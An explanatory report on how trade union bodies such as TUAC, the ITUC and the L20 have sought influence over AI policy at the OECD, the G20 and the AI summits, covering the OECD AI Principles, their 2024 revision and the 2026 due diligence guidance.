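# Trade unions and AI at the OECD, the G20 and the AI summits

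## Who speaks for workers in these forums

Trade unions take part in international AI policy through a few umbrella bodies. A union in one country usually belongs to a national centre, such as the Trades Union Congress (TUC) in Britain or the AFL-CIO in the United States, and national centres join international organisations that lobby governments on their behalf. These organisations have a standing right to be consulted at the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. At the G20, which brings together nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union, their role depends on which country is chairing. They have no settled role at the AI summits that governments have held since 2023.

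| Body | Who belongs to it | Where it speaks for workers |
|---|---|---|
| International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) | National union centres worldwide | G20 and G7, the United Nations system, AI summits |
| Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) | National union centres in OECD countries | OECD; also G20 and G7, jointly with the ITUC |
| UNI Global Union | Unions in service industries | Its own industries; international work on AI |
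| Labour 20 (L20) | Unions of the G20 countries | G20 |
| Labour 7 (L7) | Unions of the G7 countries | G7 |

The ITUC is the largest of these and dates from 2006, when two older confederations merged. TUAC has 59 affiliated national centres in 32 OECD countries, plus a few associated unions in countries that work with the OECD. The global union federations organise by industry. They include IndustriALL, for mining, energy and manufacturing; Education International, for teachers; and UNI Global Union, which was active on AI before governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019. These federations reach the OECD partly through TUAC. In Education International's *Bob Harris completes 17 years as TUAC chair*, the federation's general secretary valued TUAC's education working group for the direct link it gave teachers' unions.

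The L20 and L7 are more like names under which unions issue statements than organisations. Union leaders lobbied the Seoul G20 summit in November 2010 as "Global Unions", according to AFP's *World union leaders urge G20 to keep promise of decent jobs* (2010). The L20 name appears a year later. The earliest document in the University of Toronto's *Labour 20*, an incomplete archive, is a joint statement with the Business 20 (B20), the employers' group, at the 2011 Cannes summit. In a typical year since then, the L20 has issued a list of priorities for the incoming presidency, a statement to labour ministers and another to leaders, and sometimes an assessment of what the ministers agreed.

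The ITUC and TUAC coordinate this output, and the same people speak for several of the organisations. Liz Shuler is president of both the AFL-CIO and TUAC (TUAC, *Your Partner at the OECD*, 2025). When the L20 issued its demands in March 2026, TUAC's *G20* (2026) quoted Shuler alongside Luc Triangle, general secretary of the ITUC, and Veronica Nilsson, general secretary of TUAC. Most TUAC affiliates also belong to the ITUC. When the ITUC, TUAC and the L20 all ask for the same clause on AI, their requests should therefore count as one coordinated demand, not three independent ones.

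### TUAC and its employer counterpart

TUAC began as an instrument of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. In *Manipulating Hegemony*, Vickers (1998) reconstructs its first years from the TUC's archives. In March 1948 the TUC and the union centres of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg convened a conference of centres that supported the plan, despite opposition from communist unions. The conference created an eleven-member committee whose functions were to be "consultative and advisory in character". Any "bona fide" union could join, which usually meant any non-communist one.

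American aid officials welcomed the committee, but the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), the intergovernmental body that distributed the aid, did not at first accept it as an adviser. A US State Department document of 1948 described the form and timing of labour's part in OEEC work as "essentially political and public relations questions". Walter Schevenels, secretary of the committee's liaison bureau in Paris, wrote to the national centres in 1950 that the OEEC had recognised the committee, but Vickers concludes that it never fully won official status there.

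The committee was good at publicity. With American help it produced 9,000 sets of posters and a million pamphlets in favour of the plan. It was also careful about what it left out. US law required at least half of the goods bought with the aid to travel on American ships, and Konrad Nordahl, the head of the Norwegian centre, objected that this would raise prices and hurt Norwegian shipping. The committee's secretary had already listed the shipping rule among the plan's weak points at a meeting in April 1948, but the report sent to national centres omitted that discussion. When a bill in Congress threatened to tighten the rule in 1949, the committee lobbied quietly against the bill, partly through the British government. Governments had their own reasons for keeping friendly unions close, and the unions kept some of their criticism private to maintain that relationship.

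In 1951 the committee handed its assets to the European arm of the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, one of the two bodies that later formed the ITUC. The OECD replaced the OEEC in September 1961, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Organisation for European Economic Co-operation*, and TUAC continued to represent labour at the new organisation. TUAC now has consultative status with the OECD and its committees. A plenary of union leaders meets twice a year to set priorities and elects the officers for four-year terms. Three standing working groups and several ad hoc ones, including one on digitalisation, prepare positions.

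Business at OECD, also known as BIAC, is the employers' equivalent of TUAC. It dates from 1962, when the OECD's Council made it the go-between for the organisation and business. On paper, the two bodies have equal status. TUAC's *OECD engagement and accession* describes TUAC as one of the OECD's "two institutional partners", and in June 2025 the two held a joint roundtable on AI at work alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting.

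BIAC has a much wider reach than TUAC. It has member federations in all 38 OECD countries, and the OECD reports that more than 3,000 business representatives sit in BIAC's 30-odd policy groups. According to the information for prospective members in Business at OECD's *About Us*, selected representatives can attend many sessions of the OECD's more than 300 committees, working parties and expert groups. TUAC has a small office in Paris, and its *Technology and digital policy* lists a single officer leading the work on technology. Around 2010, TUAC put union participation at about 400 representatives a year across all TUAC and OECD meetings. That figure counts attendance, while BIAC's counts nominations, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio. But AI now comes up in OECD work on employment, education, health, corporate conduct and digital policy, and TUAC has so few staff that it has to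 choose which of those meetings to attend.

### Three kinds of access

Unions have a permanent consultative role at the OECD through TUAC. TUAC takes part in the annual Ministerial Council Meeting, the OECD's highest-level forum, and in the consultation that the chairing country holds beforehand. It has observers in some committees. It also meets the secretary-general and the member countries' ambassadors once a year in the Liaison Committee.

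The OECD's *Consultation Meeting with Representatives of the Trade Union Advisory Committee* (2017) summarises one such meeting. On 12 December 2016, delegates from 34 countries and the EU, most of them ambassadors, spent three hours discussing growth, inequality and trade with union leaders. Stefan Körzell of the German union federation recommended public investment of 2% of GDP in infrastructure and education. Christian Kastrop, an OECD director, replied that quality mattered more than quantity. TUAC's general secretary raised trade union rights in Korea, and the Korean delegate defended the imprisonment of a former union president. The unions got answers on the record from people with authority, but no decision, because the meeting had no text to negotiate. The Austrian ambassador suggested inviting TUAC and BIAC to some meetings of the Council, where governments make decisions.

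Unions' official access to the G20 depends on the country holding the presidency. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and each year's presidency sets the agenda and decides which outside bodies to recognise as engagement groups, the official sources of advice from business, labour, civil society and others. A sympathetic host can be quite open to unions, but that does not guarantee them results. The L20 met in South Africa in July 2025, during the country's presidency, yet FES's *Labour in the G20* (2025), from a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, judged that unions were "welcomed but offered little". In 2026 the United States, as host, declined to recognise the L20 at all, as IndustriALL's *Global unions call for defence of democracy and workers’ rights at G20* noted. The L7 has a similar weakness. In December 2025, TUAC (2025) relayed the L7's warning that G7 governments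 were sidelining their own work on labour and employment.

Employers also depend on the presidency's choice, though they lose less if it refuses them. For 2026 the White House chose the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, instead of the usual B20 arrangement under the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Fox Business' *Business Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20*. Business therefore kept an official channel. The Chamber continued planning a B20 summit, and Diplomatic Courier's *In Washington, B20 Attendees Consider How to Turn Policy into Investment* (2026) reported that the Chamber expected thousands of delegates that November.

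The AI summits give unions the weakest access, because the host chooses whom to invite. No rule guarantees unions a seat, and an invitation to one summit does not entitle them to attend the next. The TUC and other organisations protested in an open letter just before the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

That summit dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, an unusual subject for a meeting of governments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses such a model, for instance to help make a biological weapon, or because people lose control over it. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Unions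 often use "existential" differently. An actors' union that calls AI an existential threat normally means that people could no longer make a living from acting, so a search for the word in union documents will return many results unrelated to extinction.

Governments took up these risks in 2023 because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was soon followed by warnings about AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No treaty or agency dealt with these risks, and in June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on them. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Unions therefore joined a process that governments had designed around safety and security. Employment ministries, the unions' usual allies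 in government, were not running it.

### Soft law and why unions contest its wording

Nearly everything these forums produce on AI is soft law, meaning principles, recommendations, declarations and guidance that no court can enforce directly. TUAC, a small union office, still spends time on the wording of these texts. In February 2026, for example, it criticised new OECD guidance on responsible AI as "risk-agnostic", although companies are free to ignore the guidance.

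One reason is that unions can use the wording of OECD recommendations in their own campaigns, and TUAC counts helping them do so among its tasks. A national centre that wants a law on software in the workplace can argue for it more easily if its government has already endorsed the principle abroad. OECD standards also matter to countries that want to join the organisation. In April 2026, while Indonesia was a candidate for membership, TUAC and an Indonesian affiliate, KSBSI, held a workshop in Jakarta on using the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to defend workers' rights.

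Those Guidelines are also the best example of a non-binding text with some institutional backing. Governments that adhere to them set up National Contact Points, offices that hear complaints against companies. In October 2025 the French office found the fashion retailer Shein in breach. TUAC pointed to 75-hour working weeks, missing contracts and serious gaps in due diligence, the process by which a company looks for harm linked to its business and deals with it. Such findings rest on the exact words of the Guidelines, so complainants cannot invoke a duty that the drafters left out. They carry no penalty, and TUAC was still calling for concrete fixes after the Shein finding. The offices also vary in quality. At the 2016 meeting TUAC announced an index to rank their performance, and Portugal's ambassador conceded that the system needed improvement. Good wording gives unions a standard to cite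 against a government or company, but much then depends on whether anyone in that country is willing to enforce it.

### A test of influence

Union bodies often present a favourable text as a victory. The political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, which Vickers quotes, is a useful check on such claims: one party has power over another to the extent that it gets the other to do something it would not otherwise have done. Applied to an international text on AI, this definition gives a three-step test.

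1. **Access.** Unions could put their demand to the drafters before the text was final.
2. **Matching wording.** The final text contains language that corresponds to the demand.
3. **A difference made.** There is evidence that the language would have been different without the unions.

Most claims of influence stop at the second step, where evidence is easy to find but weak, because governments may have wanted the same words anyway. At that 2016 meeting the American ambassador, Daniel Yohannes, stressed the benefits of higher minimum wages and collective bargaining, so a sentence on bargaining in a later OECD paper could reflect the US government's views as much as TUAC's. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, is another possible source, because drafters elsewhere can borrow phrases from its conventions.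 Employers sometimes ask for the same things as unions. The L20 and B20 issued a joint statement on work in the digital economy in 2017 and another on skills and social protection in 2018, and a G20 promise of more training would match the wishes of both.

Better evidence of union influence would be a pair of drafts in which a phrase appears only after a union submission, or confirmation from an official who had resisted the change. A comparable text that governments negotiated without unions would also help. Praise from officials is weaker evidence. At TUAC's sixtieth anniversary in 2008, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said that a major report on inequality had been "inspired by TUAC's concerns" (TUAC 2008). He may well have meant it, but he was speaking at a celebration and did not identify anything in the report that would have been different without TUAC. Union bodies' own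 accounts need the same caution, since the affiliates who read them also fund those bodies.

The third step is demanding, and failing it does not show that unions had no effect, because negotiators rarely publish their drafts. The shipping campaign of 1949 left almost no public trace, and historians know of it because the letters survived in an archive. For recent texts on AI, union influence will often be possible but unproven.

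A test based on wording also misses some forms of power. Vickers draws on the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued that power includes the ability to keep a subject off the agenda. Unions may have persuaded drafters to drop a harmful clause before the text was published. And if a presidency convenes no working group on employment, there is no employment text to compare with the unions' demands.

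## How unions worked on the OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are the ten principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Five set out values for everyone who builds or uses AI, such as transparency and accountability. The other five are advice to governments on subjects such as research funding and the labour market. Ministers adopted the Principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed a version drawn from them the following month. By the end of 2023, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries had adhered to them. Governments that adhere make a political commitment to do their best but are not legally bound.

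### From expert group to ministers

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of government delegates, agreed to set up an expert group to work out what a recommendation on AI should cover. According to the OECD, the group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. The committee then drafted a Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May.

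Unions took part from the first meeting. Two of the 55 members on the OECD's list of participants, Anna Byhovskaya and Christina Colclough, held TUAC's seats. Byhovskaya was a senior policy adviser at TUAC, and Colclough directed UNI Global Union's work on platform workers, digitalisation and trade. Kelly Ross, deputy policy director of the AFL-CIO, contributed without being a member. BIAC had four members, including staff of IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI and DeepMind each had an employee among the invited experts. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33 members, mostly from ministries for industry, science or digital affairs, though Germany's delegate, Michael Schönstein, came from its labour ministry.

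Unions had a say while the experts were deciding what the principles should cover, but less say over the final wording, because the committee's government delegates wrote and approved the draft. TUAC is one of four stakeholder groups attached to that committee, along with groups for business, civil society and internet engineers, but it has no vote.

### Union demands and the 2019 text

Unions had prepared for this work. In 2017 TUAC published its first priorities on AI, and UNI Global Union published *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which was meant for shop stewards and workers as well as for the designers and managers of AI systems. UNI's demands included transparency, a "human-in-command" approach, unbiased systems, shared benefits and a just transition, the union term for economic change that does not leave the affected workers to bear the cost. UNI also wanted bans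 on assigning legal responsibility to robots and on an AI arms race.

After the first expert meeting, TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out nine more detailed demands. TUAC complained that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training", while collective bargaining and just transition funds were "not on the radar" in some debates.

The most important passage for unions in the Recommendation is principle 2.4, on the labour market. Under this principle, governments should act, "including through social dialogue", to secure a "fair transition for workers" as AI comes into use, for example through training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and access to new opportunities. Governments should also work with stakeholders "to enhance the safety of workers and the quality of jobs". Two other passages concern workers directly. AI developers and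 users should respect "internationally recognised labour rights", among other values, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, "including in the workplace".

| TUAC's demand in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2019 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and pay for workers' transitions | "Fair transition", with training and support | Any commitment of money |
| Fairer outcomes through collective bargaining | "Social dialogue" | Bargaining |
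| Humans in command, with a right to an explanation | "Capacity for human determination"; information that lets people challenge an outcome | An enforceable right |
| Audits for bias and security; attention to liability | Risk management; AI actors "accountable" | Audits, and rules on who pays for harm |
| Union participation in running training policy | Governments to "work closely with stakeholders" | A defined role for unions |
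| Compulsory simulation and validation when testing AI | Governments to "consider" controlled testing | Any obligation to test |

The principles use the milder term "social dialogue" in several places. Social dialogue can mean no more than an exchange of information, whereas bargaining ends in an agreement that binds the employer. The principles also never use the words "trade union". TUAC said that they recognised unions as a relevant stakeholder, but they do so only by implication, because their definition of stakeholders covers every organisation and individual that AI involves or affects.

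Unions clearly met the access step of the three-step test of influence, because they could put their demands to the experts months before the committee approved a draft. The final text matches some of those demands, though usually in a weaker form.

Whether unions influenced the wording is harder to establish. The phrases "including through social dialogue" and "including in the workplace" read like insertions, because each sentence would be complete without them. A union delegate could well have proposed them, but so could an official from the German labour ministry. In the preamble, the drafters also cited a 2016 statement by OECD labour ministers, so they had earlier language on labour markets to draw on.

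The broader demands are even harder to trace to unions. By the time the expert group met, many organisations had published principles for AI. A compilation by the Australian consultant Roger Clarke includes UNI's list among 22 documents, with others from engineers, technology companies and parliaments, so a general call for transparency could have come from many sources other than unions. Unions most plausibly influenced the phrase on social dialogue, but this remains unproven.

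### What TUAC still wanted

TUAC welcomed the result in *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, praising the link between AI and human rights, the obligations on everyone involved in developing or using AI, and above all the commitment to a fair transition through social dialogue. UNI published much the same text with comments from its own leaders. Colclough said she was proud of her part in the work, and that unions must now use the principles "to hold our governments accountable". Christy Hoffman, UNI Global Union's general secretary, called them a "much needed regulatory framework", although they are not binding.

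The same statement had a list of subjects that needed more attention:

- **Transparency.** TUAC wanted to open up algorithms that affect pay, for example those that set prices on online platforms.
- **Liability.** It raised the question of who answers for a machine that damages a worker's physical or mental health.
- **Workers' data.** It asked for data protection and for standards on monitoring performance with AI, including through sensors and smart gloves.
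- **Bias.** It was concerned about discrimination by AI systems in human resources.

TUAC also called for stronger bargaining and co-determination rights. Co-determination gives workers' representatives a legal right to share in certain company decisions. TUAC wanted workers to negotiate the goals of a technology "from the very beginning", whereas consultation often starts after management has chosen a system. The Recommendation contains general language on transparency, privacy and accountability, but no procedure for an employee who suspects that software has unfairly cut her hours. Finally, TUAC asked for union representation on the AI Observatory, the hub that the OECD was about to set up to track national policies.

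### The 2024 revision

The OECD revised the Recommendation twice after the spread of generative AI. In November 2023 governments updated the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted a broader revision, the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair transition and social dialogue | Governments should take steps | Unchanged |
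| Workers who lose their jobs | Training, support and new opportunities | Adds "including through social protection" |
| AI at work | Safety of workers and quality of jobs | Adds the quality of public services |
| Labour rights | A value to respect | Also a risk to manage |
| Explaining a result | Plain information for people who challenge it | Plain information for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful" |
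| Human control | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Harmful or misbehaving systems | No separate clause | Means to override, repair or decommission them safely |
| False or misleading content | No separate clause | Means to protect information integrity, where technically feasible |

The most useful change on work for unions is the one on labour rights. The 2019 list of risks that AI developers and users were supposed to manage included privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The 2024 list adds "labour and intellectual property rights", and the same clause now covers responsible business conduct, the OECD's term for the standards in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. A union can therefore argue that a company should look for threats to labour rights before they cause harm, not just promise to respect those rights.

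The clause on explanations is a mixed result for workers. It now calls for plain information about a system's data and logic for everyone affected, including people who aren't contesting a decision. But the new qualification lets an employer argue that explaining a shift-scheduling system is not feasible or not useful. People who challenge a result should still get information that enables them to do so, but that provision no longer requires the information to be plain. The revised preamble also omits the 2016 labour ministers' statement. It replaces a long list of instruments with a general reference to OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and business conduct, but not employment.

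In a report to ministers that April, the OECD (2024) gave its reasons for the changes. For the new clause on overriding and decommissioning systems, it cited discussions about people losing control over AI, which it described as a key topic at the Bletchley Park summit. A concern that governments had discussed at the summit had therefore led to a clause in an OECD standard within six months. The OECD mentioned no union proposal when it explained why it had added labour rights and social protection. It said it had added public services because AI could improve their quality, which is a different aim from protecting the people who work in them.

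According to the same report, governments had reported more than 200 initiatives under the labour market principle of the 2019 text, mainly on skills and education, but efforts to monitor AI's effect on jobs and to help workers through transitions appeared "limited to date". TUAC had warned of something close to this in 2018.

The report has stronger examples, but they are weak evidence that the Principles changed anything. France, Germany and Italy require employers to get the agreement of workers' representatives before using digital technology to monitor staff, but the German and Italian rules date from the early 1970s. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI promised workers a "seat at the table", including through collective bargaining, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

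### Binding law and the ministers' silence

In its statement to the 2024 Ministerial Council Meeting, TUAC (2024) went beyond asking for better principles and called for binding legislation on how AI can affect rights at work. It argued that soft law, such as the principles and standards that technology companies publish for themselves, was "insufficient" to prevent harm. But it also cited the OECD AI Principles, which are themselves soft law, to support its case for social dialogue.

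In its chapter on AI, "Humans in control of artificial intelligence", TUAC wrote about control at work and did not discuss the loss of control that had prompted the new override clause. It worried about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It cited OECD surveys on the faster pace of work and evidence that employers had used AI to predict and interfere with attempts to organise a union. It also argued that discrimination by an algorithm is hard for workers to detect, and that unclear rules on accountability make existing equality law harder to use. TUAC was also concerned that the cost of developing AI gives market power to a few large companies, which could hurt workers.

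Two weeks after the meeting, TUAC general secretary Veronica Nilsson repeated in *Urgent action needed to guard against risks and harms from artificial intelligence* (2024) that "principles and codes of conduct are not sufficient".

TUAC nevertheless considered the revised Recommendation a positive step. Nilsson called it "a starting point" and asked governments to turn it into regulation, with guidance from the OECD. She criticised the meeting's other main text, the ministerial statement, which set out ministers' shared position on the economy, trade and climate. In TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* (2024), she said the statement had "no reference to trade unions, collective bargaining or even social dialogue".

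The omission occurred even though unions had access to the process. TUAC had submitted detailed comments and presented them at a consultation with the OECD and Japan, which was chairing the meeting. Nilsson then attended the meeting with union leaders from Japan and France. The Recommendation's phrase on social dialogue was five years old by then, and ministers only had to leave it in place. Governments had to draft the statement afresh, and they included no such phrase. The wording that unions welcomed in 2019 had lasted, but it had not become the OECD's usual wording on work.

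### The demand to negotiate in 2026

In its statement for the June 2026 ministerial meeting, TUAC was more specific about what employers should have to do. It asked for regulation, with enforcement, that would require employers to "inform, consult and negotiate with workers and their unions" over developing and deploying AI in the workplace (TUAC, 2026). An employer can inform staff with a notice and consult them without changing its plans, but a duty to negotiate requires it to try to reach an agreement.

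TUAC also wanted companies to be required to invest in retraining, and it wanted workers to have meaningful control over how employers collect and use their data. Its concerns extended to the AI industry's own workers, including people who label data and moderate content. Citing the ILO, it warned of emerging evidence that generative AI was reducing entry-level hiring.

Finland chaired the 2026 meeting, whose main theme was industrial policy. In a paragraph on technology and labour, the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026) says that a "human-centric" transformation of industry requires good working conditions, lifelong learning, and "appropriate guardrails and human oversight". The paragraph ends: "Social dialogue can support these efforts." The next paragraph endorses the responsible use of AI in line with the OECD AI Principles. The statement does not mention unions, collective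 bargaining or a duty to negotiate.

This is a small gain over the 2024 statement that Nilsson criticised, because the sentence mentions social dialogue. But "can support" is not a commitment, and Finland issued the document under its sole responsibility, so the sentence is not a position that all the ministers agreed on.

The chair and TUAC disagreed sharply on regulation. TUAC had attacked "simplification" as a label for dismantling workplace and environmental protections. The chair wrote favourably of regulatory simplification, provided that governments kept high standards for health and the environment, but did not include labour standards in that condition.

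Politicians elsewhere have been willing to go further. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which includes parliamentarians from other OECD countries when it debates the OECD's work, adopted a draft resolution on AI and jobs. In the draft, which is in Karamanli's report *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee invites governments to promote social dialogue with unions and employers, "including through collective bargaining", and to assess an AI system's likely effects together with workers' representatives before deployment. Karamanli is a French member of the assembly's socialist group, and parliamentarians don't have to carry out what they recommend. Still, the draft shows that an international text on AI can include collective bargaining when national governments aren't writing it.

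### Union seats in the OECD's AI bodies

TUAC asked in 2019 for a place on the AI Observatory and got something close to that. The OECD launched the Observatory in February 2020 with a Network of Experts on AI, which contributes to it. Colclough was a member of the network, and the programme for its first meeting (OECD, 2020) lists her as a speaker in a discussion of international co-operation.

The main body is now the Working Party on AI Governance, which dates from 2022 and directs the OECD's work on AI policy. Its members are mostly national officials. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, TUAC participates alongside BIAC and the groups for civil society and internet engineers, and all four nominate people to the expert network. The working party's remit includes studying future developments in AI and helping governments and others to assess and manage its risks. TUAC can therefore raise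 severe risks there if it chooses.

Most of the detailed discussion happens in expert groups within the network. Under the OECD (2024) terms of reference, TUAC, like BIAC, can propose up to two full members for each group and further people as observers. Each group's co-chairs decide whether to invite them, and review their places every year. The OECD can also invite other experts, some of whom may work for technology companies.

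These seats give unions limited power. The expert groups are advisory and cannot issue official guidance. Co-chairs look for consensus but can proceed with the agreement of just over half the participants, so two union members cannot block a text. The work is unpaid and takes at least two and a half hours a month for each group. Following all six groups that existed in April 2024 would have taken one person at least 15 hours a month, a heavy load for a secretariat with a single technology officer. TUAC can share the work by nominating people from affiliates and global unions, as it did with Colclough in 2018.

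Confidentiality rules also make influence hard to trace, so outsiders would probably never find out if a union member persuaded a group to change a report. Participants need the source's permission to release material from a group, and published summaries attribute remarks to individuals only with their consent.

The OECD body closest to the debate about frontier AI is the Expert Group on AI Futures, formed in April 2023. It covers subjects from the effects of generative AI on employment to the risks of more advanced systems. None of its three original co-chairs came from a union. They were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of AI; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Schönstein, who had represented Germany in the 2018 expert group. The OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) lists Schönstein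 as a German labour ministry official. By June 2024, when the OECD (2024) recorded the group's fifth meeting, he had moved to the Federal Chancellery, and the group no longer had a co-chair from a labour ministry. TUAC could still nominate members to it on the same terms as to any other expert group.

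## The OECD's AI guidance for companies

Under the OECD AI Principles, companies should respect labour rights, but the Principles contain no procedure for checking whether an AI system threatens those rights. The OECD published such a procedure on 19 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies the older OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to companies that build, supply or use AI. TUAC had supported the project from the start and gave feedback on the text, but on the day of publication it called the guidance a missed opportunity.

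### The Guidelines and the complaints system

Governments adopted the Guidelines in 1976 and last updated them in 2023. They are recommendations from governments to companies on human rights, industrial relations, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and other subjects. They are voluntary for companies, but governments commit to promoting them. The most useful provision for unions, in the employment chapter, is that companies should respect workers' right to form or join a union of their choice and not interfere with that choice.

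The 2023 version also calls for due diligence on harm connected with technology. According to OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, civil society groups had campaigned for this and then spent two years working with unions for strong guidance on AI.

In ordinary corporate risk management, a risk is something that could hurt the company, such as a lawsuit. In the Guidelines, it is the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society. What a company should do about such harm depends on how it is involved:

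- **It causes the harm.** It should stop and provide a remedy.
- **It contributes substantially to harm by others.** It should end its contribution, help to remedy the damage and use its influence over the others involved.
- **It has a direct link to the harm through a business partner.** It should press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm.

A union that thinks a company has fallen short can complain to a National Contact Point, as can any individual or other organisation. The case can be filed where the company operates or where it is based, and it can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. The contact point offers mediation or conciliation. When the case ends, it must publish a final statement, which can include recommendations. In November 2026 TUAC launched a handbook for unions on using this route. TUAC's *Multinationals must respect labour rights from headquarters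 to suppliers* explains that a complaint does not require a lawyer and can cover violations anywhere in a company's supply chain.

### Whom the guidance covers and what they should do

Two OECD working parties oversaw the AI guidance, one on AI governance and one on responsible business conduct. They drew on an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, civil society and workers' organisations. TUAC, BIAC and OECD Watch commented. The working parties' parent committees approved the text on 26 January 2026.

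The OECD (2026) sorts companies into three overlapping groups. Suppliers provide the inputs for AI, including data labelling, computing power and finance. Developers design, build, deploy and operate the systems. Users include any business that relies on AI in its own work, such as a bank that uses it to screen job applicants. Under the guidance, small companies should also carry out due diligence, in proportion to their size and the severity of the harm.

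All three groups should follow the same six steps, which the OECD took from its general guidance on due diligence.

| Step | What a company should do | Where workers and unions come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies | Adopt policies and make senior managers and the board responsible | Unions take an active part in drawing up risk policies |
| 2. Assessment | Look for possible harm, study the worst risks and rank them | The company consults unions before and during projects that affect workers |
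| 3. Prevention | Stop or reduce harm, and press business partners to do so | Employers explain the system's design and purpose, and set up grievance procedures |
| 4. Tracking | Check whether the measures work | The company shares information about incidents with unions |
| 5. Communication | Publish the main risks and the response to them | Workers get information in a form they can use |
| 6. Remedy | Restore people, as far as possible, to their position before the harm | Workers can seek compensation, an apology or an end to the system's use |

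Most of the detail in the table comes from the OECD's "practical examples", and the OECD warns that not every example will suit every situation. Some of the wording is even weaker. An employer that uses AI for operational decisions "may need to engage" with workers and unions, and this engagement "can include" the measures listed under prevention.

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic". The guidance explains how to look for harm, but it does not set out systematically which harms to expect or how to deal with each. Suppose a retailer buys software that sets its staff's shifts. Its managers would learn from the guidance that AI for managing workers is potentially high-risk, and that they should ask staff about it and rank what they find by severity and likelihood. But the guidance does not mention that such software can make hours unpredictable, or how much notice of a shift is reasonable,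 so the managers would have to think of asking about hours themselves.

### TUAC's objections

Veronica Nilsson set out the unions' complaints in TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. Some are correct, but others overstate what is missing from the guidance.

TUAC's claim that the guidance does not mention the many ways workplace AI can harm workers is wrong if taken literally. The list of potentially high-risk uses includes recruitment and the management of workers, and one scenario deals with software that monitors staff. But these scattered examples do not explain how AI can speed up work, discriminate in promotion or hide the reasons for a dismissal, and the OECD does not match remedies to those problems. TUAC had wanted a text that unions could compare with a company's practice to find the gaps, and its criticism is fair on that point.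 The introduction says that AI should enhance human work and not replace it, yet the only measure in the six steps that would help an employee whose job is at risk is retraining.

TUAC is right that the guidance does not mention the ILO Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, which covers freedom of association, collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, discrimination and workplace safety. The OECD cites a different ILO text, a declaration on multinational companies, and advises developers to catalogue the labour standards that apply to their systems. A well-informed company would find the fundamental rights that way, but a direct reference would have made them harder to overlook. Such omissions are common in AI ethics guidelines. Fewer than one in five mention international labour standards, according to an ILO paper covered in Human Resources Director's *AI ethics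 guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

The complaint about supply chains is the least accurate. TUAC criticised a "failure to acknowledge labour rights violations occurring across the AI value chain" and cases of AI being used against freedom of association. The OECD does acknowledge that data enrichment, the labelling and cleaning of data for AI, has led to harmful labour practices. In one of its scenarios, a company buys medical images from a supplier whose staff label graphic pictures without psychological support. The OECD concludes that the buyer is directly linked to the harm and could start contributing to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. Another scenario is about union-busting. Both scenarios are invented, however, and TUAC could reasonably have expected documented cases.

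Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, points to subcontracted data workers who have filed complaints in Kenyan courts and lost their jobs for trying to unionise. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, describes platforms that pay remote workers by the task, and only if the client approves the result. It also cites a Fairwork survey that found substantially worse conditions for workers in the Global South than in the North, even when they did the same tasks for the same client.

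Manushya also criticises a footnote that excludes two parts of the supply chain, mining and the manufacture of hardware components, which the OECD covers in separate guidance. Data labelling is within scope, so a union for data workers can use the text, but a miners' union would have to use the separate guidance.

TUAC has since raised the subject in another part of the OECD. On 3 November 2026, at a policy dialogue on social protection and development, it pressed for stronger labour rights throughout the AI value chain. According to its report three days later, it warned that data annotators and platform workers face obstacles to freedom of association. In February, TUAC had said it hoped later OECD work would fill the gaps in the guidance. It could repeat that demand at the November meeting, but it could not amend the guidance there.

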